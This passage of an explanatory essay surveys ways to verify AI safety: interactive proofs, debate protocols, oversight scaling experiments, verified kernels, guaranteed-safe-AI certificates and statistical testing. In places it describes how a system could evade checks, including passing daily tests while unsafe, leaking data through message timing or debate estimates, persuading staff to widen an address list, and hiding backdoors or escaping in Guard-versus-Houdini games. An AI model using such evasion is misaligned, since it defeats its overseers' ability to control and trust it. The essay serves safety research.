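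Checks that only observe behaviour are easier to evade. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that faces a longer test every day. On day 100, the test covers inputs 0 to 100, and that day's version behaves well on those inputs but badly on all later ones. The next day's version behaves well up to 101, and so on, so the system passes every test even though no version is safe. A check that reads the code might do better, as it might with Agarwal's threshold θ.

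Starting a new version before its check has finished is also risky. The company can avoid this by keeping the old version in service until the check is done.

### Supervising the supervisors

A developer might ask a second AI system to supervise the first, a third to supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such chain of supervisors gives a lasting guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will have blind spots, as the daily test does. A supervisor strong enough to avoid them would itself be a general AI and might become unreliable when it modified itself.

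The theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor modifies itself under a rule that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be able to carry out any computation, but a program can do that without changing its own code. The company could freeze a capable supervisor and protect it in the same way as G. Its code would then stay the same, which removes the particular uncertainty the theorem is about.

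Freezing a supervisor doesn't make its judgements correct, though, and if M keeps improving, the frozen supervisor will eventually have to judge work it could not have done itself.

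## Can a weak verifier check the claims of a stronger system?

A supervisor can sometimes judge work it could not have done itself, no matter how capable the system that did it is. One of the simplest examples is a check for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s.

Suppose a data centre multiplies two matrices X and Y, which are square grids of numbers with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and sends the result Z to the security team's laptop. Repeating the work by the usual method would take a trillion small multiplications. The laptop can do this instead:

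1. After receiving Z, make a list r of 10,000 random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply Y by r, then multiply X by the result.
3. Multiply Z by r, and reject Z if the answer differs from the one in step 2.

If Z is right, the two answers always agree. Suppose Z has a mistake in row 5, column 8. Changing the eighth random number from 0 to 1 then changes the gap between the two answers in row 5, whatever the other random numbers are. At most one of those two values can make the gap zero, so each round misses the mistake at most half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh random numbers, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 1,048,576. Those rounds take the laptop about 6 billion multiplications, less than 1 per cent of the number in the full calculation.

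This bound holds for every wrong Z, so it doesn't matter how clever the prover is, as long as it can't predict r. If the laptop's random number generator is predictable, a capable prover might be able to choose mistakes that cancel out.

### A sum with too many terms to add

The sum-check protocol, from around 1990, lets a verifier check a sum that it could never add up itself, by asking the prover a series of questions. Take the formula "(a or b) and c". Of the eight ways to choose true or false for a, b and c, three make it true. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes the polynomial (a + b − ab)c, and its eight values add up to 3. Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4.

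1. The verifier asks for the total as a function of a, with b and c already summed over. The true function is a + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends a false function whose values add up to 4, such as 2a + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 10. The prover's function gives 21 there, so the prover now has to defend 21 as the total when a = 10. (The true total is 11.)
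3. The verifier asks for this total as a function of b. The true function is 10 − 9b, but the prover needs values that add up to 21, so it sends 10 + b. The verifier picks b = 5, and the claim becomes 15.
4. The prover sends 15c as the function of c. The verifier picks c = 2, and the claim becomes 30.
5. The verifier puts a = 10, b = 5 and c = 2 into the original polynomial, gets −70, and rejects the claim.

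The protocol works because two different straight lines meet at most once. A false function passes a round only if the verifier happens to pick the one number where it agrees with the true function. If the verifier chooses from a million numbers (and does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about that size), the chance of this is at most one in a million per round. Longer formulas lead to curves that can meet more often, but the verifier can compensate by choosing from more numbers. The verifier needs only 300 rounds for a formula with 300 variables, which has 2^300 assignments.

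Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. His theorem, published in 1992, is that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier using random numbers can check the answers of a prover with unlimited computing power.

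This includes questions with no known short certificate, such as whether a ReLU network meets a requirement on every input. A powerful enough prover could convince a verifier running on a laptop that the network does, for instance by using a sum-check to show that the number of inputs that break the requirement is zero. The equality also means that a polynomial-time verifier with a single prover cannot check answers to the halting problem this way, or to the EXPSPACE-complete questions about simplified transformers.

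But an honest prover must compute the true functions, which can require adding up all 2^300 terms. No physical computer could do that, however intelligent the system running on it. Later protocols, called doubly efficient, keep the prover's work polynomial too, but they cover only calculations that were already feasible.

The claim also needs an exact mathematical form. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. The example above suggests why. A person can judge whether a contract is fair with or without clause a, but cannot say how fair it is when a = 10.

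### Small proof checkers

If the prover can write down a complete formal proof, the verifier can check it without asking questions. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. People who rely on a Lean proof have to trust the kernel, but not the person or system that found the proof.

They also have to understand the statement that was proved. A Lean proof that the office agent only writes to addresses on L would be worthless if someone had defined L as the list of all addresses.

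If an AI system writes its mathematics in ordinary prose, someone has to read it, and experts miss mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras formalized one of their main theorems in Lean, mostly to learn the language. The Lean version's numerical constants differ from the paper's, and the three researchers advise unsure readers to trust the Lean constants.

Most of what a company wants to know about its agent isn't mathematics, though. No kernel can check whether a contract protects the company, for example, because that depends on human judgement at many points.

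### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to help a human judge. The two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

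A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous, because Bob needs to attack only one weak point. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks how many of them are below 500,000. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

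Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result still holds when the judge can consult a black box. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. Unlike debaters in an ordinary argument, however, these two could not make up evidence, because they could only reveal real pixels.

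The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a debate about a calculation made of simple logical operations, each with two inputs. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every operation, and the other, Bob, points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, which total 23 bits for a calculation with a million operations. But this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake.

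Real AI systems can't do unlimited computation. In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited time. One debater, Alice, writes out the argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, can work through the same steps and point to the first wrong one, and the judge checks only that step.

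Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for people giving different answers to the same question. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. Alice estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with the estimate.

Small errors in many estimates could add up, so the theorem limits how sensitive the conclusion may be to them. If no estimate is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with K². By the formula in the paper, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements even when K is 1. The proof may not need that many, but a company should still expect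 to need more than a handful.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Requiring Alice to write out everything creates a lot of work. It would take less work if Alice could break a claim into parts and explain only the part that Bob questions. But a dishonest Alice could exploit this, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a quick test that shows x isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten statements is false. But to find out which, he would have to find a factor, and the security of a widely used form of encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. If Bob guesses wrong, Alice wins. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had also arisen naturally in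 experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Bob gives each of Alice's statements a probability. Alice then picks one statement and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and they continue with that statement. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right.

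If Bob knows that one of ten statements is false but not which one, he can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true statement. Bob's probability for it was off by only 0.1, so Alice earns little. If Alice hides the flaw again among ten parts of that statement, Bob's error in the next round is at most 0.01.

The main theorem makes different assumptions for an honest and a dishonest Alice. To win, an honest Alice must know the answers to all the smaller questions that could come up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts cause only small errors in the conclusion. A dishonest Alice loses on average without either assumption, but Bob needs more computing power than she has. The extra computing power includes a factor of 64 if Alice divides each claim into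 two parts, and about a billion if she divides it into ten.

Arguments are more stable in some subjects than in others. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a few bad studies won't change the majority. But a mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so small chances of error in each part add up. Suppose Alice splits a proof with a million steps into halves, then quarters, and so on. By the theorem's measure, training might need about a million debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than having Bob pick steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for less exact ones.

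An earlier version of the paper had a related problem. It defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

The guarantee also covers only the average reward over many debates, so it doesn't certify the verdict in any one of them. The proof shows that a successful Bob exists by constructing one with a procedure that requires the right answers in advance, but ordinary training still has to find such a Bob. I think this is the most important gap between the theorem and a working method, and mathematics alone is unlikely to close it.

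### Doing without the second debater

Debate also needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and return to a single prover. Other researchers had already proved that a single prover can't work for every calculation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

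Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers changed. The verifier can then check a random sample. If more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, 500 checks will find at least one wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The full protocol is more complicated, because later questions may depend on earlier answers, and the prover could change its answers partway through. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover commit to a kind of checksum at the start.

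They argue that the assumption is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes and no important result should depend on a single answer. That is reasonable for a review of many studies, but one of their own examples is a long legal contract, where a single clause can be very costly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the same example and mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. The assumption also fails for the office agent's address rule, because one leaked payroll breaks the rule.

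Chen and colleagues have a second protocol for black boxes that behave like simple polynomials, as a database would after some preparation. The verifier needs only one query, but the protocol is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time.

### Judges who can be swayed

All these theorems represent the judge as an algorithm or a source of answers, and don't account for a debater who is right but dull. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much style matters. They had language models write debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side anchored the judge on early information, slipped in fallacies, used jargon, or was long-winded. Across the debates, the two sides used these rhetorical tricks equally often.

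Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show that any single trick worked. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so an average debater might have less influence. But nobody had trained these debaters to win over human judges, which debate training would do.

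A debater can manipulate a debate even when the verdict is correct, because there are usually many ways to win and the debater can choose between them for some other purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this for doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice can give slightly inaccurate estimates without losing. She can adjust them to reveal information unrelated to the question. Each adjustment conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Alice is then doing much the same as the agent that hides the payroll in the timing of permitted messages. Holland and colleagues propose looking for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this method but doesn't prevent every leak.

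### Guards and Houdinis

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In its games, one language model, the Guard, tries to supervise another, Houdini, which tries to get past it. The paper took each model's general ability from its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a player rated 400 points below the opponent is expected to score about 9 per cent of the points.

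For each game, Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play and gave every model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They then fitted lines to show how these ratings rose with general ability, and used the lines to estimate the Guard's chances against a Houdini 400 points stronger:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two stronger models have argued | 51.7% |
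| Mafia | Help a group of villagers find the one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. The estimates also assume that the Guard can use the best number of intermediate steps. It could supervise a slightly stronger model, which would supervise a stronger one, and so on, but every step would have to succeed.

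The trends differed between games. Stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge, at least on one set of questions about common misconceptions. In Backdoor Code, added capability helped Houdinis more than Guards because stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

I wouldn't read these percentages as the odds of successfully supervising a future system. The models were following instructions to act hostile, and they are much less capable than the models of late 2026. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In the Wargames, another language model decided what happened, and in 12 per cent of the games it introduced the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate.

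The results do show that a weak verifier's success depends heavily on the task. In Freivalds' check, each round has at least an even chance of exposing any mistake in Z, and the verifier doesn't need to understand how the prover made the mistake. In Backdoor Code, the Guard has to search for a backdoor that Houdini hid. If the Guard had the input that triggers the backdoor, it could run the program and see the wrong output, but Houdini has no reason to reveal that input.

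### When an honest prover has nothing to show

Suppose the office agent is trustworthy and tries to prove that it will keep behaving well. If someone had specified what a particular plan must achieve, the agent could attach a proof that the plan achieves it. But the agent's future behaviour depends on requests nobody has made yet, and it may be unable to predict how it would respond to all of them.

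Even a precise statement about a fixed network may be infeasible to prove. Verifying ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so some safe networks have no short certificate of safety unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. An interactive proof doesn't need a short certificate, but the honest prover might have to do an infeasible amount of computation to answer the verifier's questions. A smarter prover might find a shortcut for a particular network, but it can't produce a short certificate for a network that has none.

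Doubly-efficient debate covers only conclusions that a person could confirm by reading a long but feasible argument. A very capable system may reach correct conclusions by calculations that don't translate into any such argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to verify these. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover could break "I will keep doing what my owners intend" into many smaller claims. If it can't find a stable way to do this, the estimator can win by giving those claims low probabilities, even if they are all true.

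## What has been proved about AI systems, and what do such proofs leave out?

An honest agent may be unable to prove that it will keep doing what its owners intend, but people have proved narrower statements about AI systems. These concern the ordinary software around a model, the accuracy of a small trained network, or a single model output, such as a program or a plan.

### The software around a model

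The proof that the office agent obeys the address rule assumes that the model M can reach the network only through the gateway G. On a real computer, this depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may use. Kernels contain bugs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) mentions one in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed from 2003 until an AI model reportedly found it. If M had that ability, it might find a kernel bug that let it bypass G.

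In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, a much smaller kernel. They wrote a precise description of how the kernel should respond to every request and proved that its C code always follows it. Ammann puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than two lines per person per working day.

A program running on seL4 needs a permission, called a capability, for everything it uses, and it cannot forge one. The company could give G the capability for the network card and M only the capability to pass messages to G. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces this kind of separation. seL4 has also done well in practice. In HACMS, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, expert attackers failed to break formally verified flight software, including software for a helicopter that carries a crew.

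Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the processor all worked correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in many common processors that let a program work out the contents of memory it had no permission to read by timing certain operations. Every step of the seL4 proof was still valid, but its model of the hardware left out timing. For the same reason, the separation proofs don't cover an M that encodes the payroll in the timing of permitted messages. They also provide no evidence about M's own judgement.

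### The accuracy of a small network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved results about the performance of trained networks themselves. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Each of their networks is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters that takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and compare what was proved with the network's actual performance. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and on average they answered 99.92 per cent of inputs correctly.

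The algorithm is simple. The attention a number receives is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, so the largest number usually gets nearly all of it. With the input 12, 40, 7, 31, for example, 40 gets tens of thousands of times as much attention as 31. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

This makes shorter proofs possible. Attention takes a weighted average, and a mixture cannot do worse than its worst ingredient. So if the network is right about every sequence that ends in 31 and consists of 40, 31 and at most one of the other two numbers, it must also be right about 12, 40, 7, 31. A proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Other shortcuts save more work but give up more accuracy:

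| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also treat many smaller numbers together | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a looser way of adding two effects | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| A short proof with a crude bound on one minor component | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

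The last row concerns a part of the network that barely affects its answers. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything it doesn't explain, and for that part the worst case was bad enough to make the guarantee worthless.

This gets worse when errors combine. Gross and colleagues replaced three of the network's matrices with simpler ones, each with a small error. The errors mostly didn't reinforce one another, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to cover the case where they all add up. The resulting bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, the problem will be much harder in a language model with dozens of layers than in their networks, which had one.

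The guarantee is also an average over random inputs. A proof of 95.31 per cent accuracy allows errors on about one input in 21, so such a proof would be useless for the address rule. Gross and colleagues' method can in principle use any exactly defined score, but nobody has defined one for good intentions.

Later researchers, including groups led by Wu and Jaburi, have continued to work on compact proofs. Their best use for now may be grading explanations of a network, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound for the same amount of work.

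Another way to deal with an opaque network is to replace it with a program that can be proved correct. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a tool that extracts the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and writes it out in Python. He and his colleagues then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm that people already understood, but a task such as drafting a contract may not have one.

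### One output at a time

A capable system can also write a program and attach a proof that the program is correct. The proof covers only the program, not the system that wrote it. Ammann reports that on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary AI models produced verified code for 27 to 82 per cent of the tasks, depending on the proof language. In 2026 a team used a general-purpose AI system to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

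The zlib theorem shows what a specification can miss, because a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. That program is obviously useless, but gaps in longer specifications are harder to spot. A proof about one program also doesn't guarantee the next one, so the verifier has to check every output.

### A plan with a certificate

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed applying this approach to powerful AI in general. Capable systems would search for proofs that programs and devices meet human requirements, small trusted programs would check the proofs, and special hardware would run only programs that have one. They argued that only this path guarantees human control of advanced AI.

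Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave such proposals a common structure. A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions can affect its environment.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

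Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order vaccines for a fridge that holds 700 boxes and now contains 250. According to the hospital's world model, the wards use between 0 and 40 boxes a day, and a delivery arrives between two and five days after the order. The specification requires that the fridge never run out or overflow during the next ten days. The AI proposes to order 200 boxes today and another 200 in five days.

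To check for shortages, the verifier assumes that the wards use 40 boxes every day and that both deliveries take five days. The stock falls to 250 − 200 = 50 just before the first delivery, then rises to 250 and falls to 50 again before the second. To check for overflow, the verifier assumes that the wards use nothing, so the stock reaches at most 250 + 200 + 200 = 650. The plan passes both checks, and these few calculations are its certificate.

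The guarantee can also be a probability. If the chance that demand exceeds 40 is at most 0.1 per cent on any given day, and the chance that each delivery is late is at most 1 per cent, then the chance that the plan fails is at most 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 1 = 3 per cent. This bound holds even if these events tend to happen together.

More complicated systems need other kinds of certificate. One is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. If that number is negative at the start and positive in every dangerous state, and no step that the world model allows takes it from negative to zero or above, the system never reaches a dangerous state. Finding such a function may be hard enough that engineers train a neural network to represent it, but checking one is much easier. The controllers in the 2026 verification competition had certificates of this kind.

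### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme, led by David Dalrymple, launched in 2024 and now has £59 million in funding. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI systems act in places like energy grids only with a mathematical guarantee. Success was meant to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

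ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for training specialised AI systems to use its tools, and moved the money to tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Dalrymple's explanation, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway.

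ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer alternative to general-purpose chat services, but its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available turned out to be false. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds in her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

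The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Further teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Work on physical systems continues on a smaller scale. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply business and built mathematical models of it.

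ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers are impossible. But the programme will now mostly test the easier part of the proposal, which is proving things about software, because software has exact rules. The new projects could show that AI makes such proofs easy to produce. They will show much less about whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a hospital or a city.

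### What if the world model is wrong?

Suppose a strike delays the vaccines for eight days. At 40 boxes a day, the hospital runs out on the seventh day. The certificate's arithmetic is still correct, but the world model didn't allow for the strike.

The hospital could use a more cautious model, in which deliveries take up to eight days. But the wards might use 320 boxes in that time, and the fridge contains only 250, so the verifier would have to reject every plan that consists of placing orders. A world model has to allow for enough possibilities to avoid false confidence, but not so many that every useful plan becomes unprovable.

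A model that has predicted well may still be unsafe to rely on. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) points out that errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and persist when the model is updated. A model of vaccine demand could be right on 99 days out of 100 and wrong on the first day of an epidemic. A capable planner can make matters worse, even without bad intent, because searching thousands of plans for the best predicted outcome tends to turn up plans that the model overrates.

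Critics of formal verification for AI safety say it faces a basic obstacle, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a proof could start from. Even with such rules, they argue, nobody could measure the starting conditions of a real situation accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about biological harm would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that researchers recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and that they have little idea what it does.

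One could prove a more modest claim about biology, such as that a machine that makes DNA will refuse any sequence on a list of known dangers. The proof wouldn't cover unlisted dangers. Großmann describes a related case in which an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction. No model could have included that fact beforehand, because it wasn't yet true.

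Proponents such as Dalrymple and colleagues say the model of the world needs to cover only effects that matter to the specification, and should exaggerate the dangers where it can't be exact. This is reasonable for a fridge or an aircraft controller, but much less convincing for a specification like "cause no harm to people", because almost every effect is relevant to it.

A second safeguard is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann describes systems with a monitor that compares observations with the model, and a backup controller that takes over when they don't match. In the hospital, the monitor would raise an alarm when the first delivery failed to arrive on the fifth day. The hospital would then have 50 boxes left, enough for little more than a day at the highest rate of use. So the backup needs its own proof, based on another world model, that it can find more vaccine in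 a day. Monitors also can't help with harm that is already irreversible when someone observes it.

Agents might also learn better models of their environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a formal model as it explores, measure the model's errors, and correct them. Some early evidence suggests that this is feasible. But an agent can measure errors only from experience, and errors measured in ordinary weeks are a poor guide to those during a strike or an epidemic.

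The proponents' most general reply is that past difficulties are a weak guide because AI will soon be much better at mathematics. They add that attackers will be too capable for anything less than proof to be enough. The benchmark results for verified code support the prediction about mathematics. However, finding proofs faster doesn't correct false assumptions. Ammann acknowledges that as machines take over the search, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they have to examine carefully. AI could help with this too by suggesting missing cases, but the hospital would then need a reason to believe that the suggestions were complete.

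### Hardware and people

Someone also has to make sure that the proof applies to the machine actually running. A vendor could prove the address rule for one version of the office agent and deliver another. Tamper-resistant hardware of the kind that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would make such a substitution harder, but the claim that a device resists tampering is a claim about physics and what attackers can do.

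People are even harder to include in a proof. Suppose M sends an employee a permitted message with a persuasive reason to add a stranger's address to L. The employee adds it, and M sends the payroll there. Every message went to an address on L, so the agent obeyed the rule. The company could require two signatures for any change to L, but then its safety would depend on whether M can persuade two people, and nobody has proved a theorem about that.

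Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doubts that developers could compete if they built only verified tools while others built general-purpose systems. He also denies that verified software can replace other work on AI safety, which seems right. A verified kernel would make it harder for a hostile system to escape, but it would do nothing about harmful advice that people choose to follow.

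### Whose values go into the specification?

Even with a perfect world model, people would still have to decide what to require of an AI system. Großmann argues that human values don't determine a single target for alignment, and separates three difficulties: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people actually want and what effects actions will have, and dealing with a target that changes.

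Deciding on a target is difficult because people disagree, and combining their views may not produce a consistent answer. Suppose the company has three owners, and a client outside the approved list asks for a contract. The agent can send it, ask a manager, or refuse. One owner ranks these options send, ask, refuse; another ranks them ask, refuse, send; and the third ranks them refuse, send, ask. Two owners prefer sending to asking, two prefer asking to refusing, and two prefer refusing to sending, so whichever option the agent chooses, a majority prefers a specific alternative.

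Changing targets pose a problem because AI systems can help to change them. If the office agent writes blunt letters for long enough, the staff may come to see bluntness as normal. The agent would then do better in a survey of their preferences without having improved. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Fixing the specification at the start avoids the problem, but it also stops the agent from keeping up with changes people make for good reasons.

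One response is to choose principles by a fair process instead of looking for the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but says it moves the difficulty to deciding which process is fair. Ammann treats the question as a research problem and wants methods that let the people affected by a system deliberate about acceptable risks.

A better reply, at least for the company, is that it doesn't need a complete account of human values. The owners who disagree about the contract can all agree that the payroll must never go to strangers. Großmann accepts that developers can sometimes achieve narrow objectives, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. So the argument counts against trying to certify once and for all that a system is aligned, but not against the proof of the address rule.

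Even narrow requirements can be disputed, though. Researchers who tried to remove gender bias from a language system deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which associations are stereotypes, and others could reasonably judge differently.

An AI system can also meet each narrow requirement and still enable harm. Großmann describes a small hacking group that would normally give up on an unfamiliar computer system. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some code for them. Each answer may be permissible, but together they make the attack possible. A specification could forbid the combination, but only if the people who wrote it had anticipated it.

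The same is true of the hospital's plan. The AI could satisfy the rule about the fridge by buying vaccine that a neighbouring hospital needs more urgently. Once someone notices, the hospital can add a rule against this, and the verifier can check the new rule too. But the certificate for the first plan did not show that the rule was missing.

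## How much confidence can tests and estimates give without a proof?

When a company can't prove that its agent meets a requirement, it can still run the agent many times and count the failures. Suppose the office agent has no gateway, and the security team gives it 3,000 test requests without seeing it break the address rule. Statisticians use a formula called the rule of three to work out how much confidence such a record justifies.

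Let p be the chance that the agent breaks the rule on any one request. If the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The team looks for the p that would make a clean record unlikely, with a chance of only 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This means that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The probability that this agent has a higher rate also depends on how plausible that was before the tests.

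An agent that leaks once in 1,000 requests and handles 10,000 a day could still leak ten times a day. To support a failure rate of at most one in a billion, the team would need about three billion tests without a failure. At one test per second, that would take 95 years on one machine, or five weeks on a thousand machines. If each test takes an hour, the total is more than 340,000 years of machine time.

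The formula also holds only if the team notices every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles. If the team wrote 30 requests and had a program reword each one 100 times, the results may give little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would support a bound of only 1 in 10.

Above all, the tests have to resemble the requests that the agent will get in use. Suppose the agent leaks the payroll only when someone sends it a tax form in Portuguese. If one request in a million contains such a form, a test of 3,000 ordinary requests will almost certainly miss the problem. If the company then opens an office in Lisbon, the rate could rise to one request in 100. An attacker who discovered the trigger could cause a leak with every request.

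Random sampling can be quite effective when test inputs match those the system receives in use. In Agarwal's threshold example, testing 300 random inputs would expose the system with θ = 0.06 about 95 per cent of the time.

### A record that fits two kinds of system

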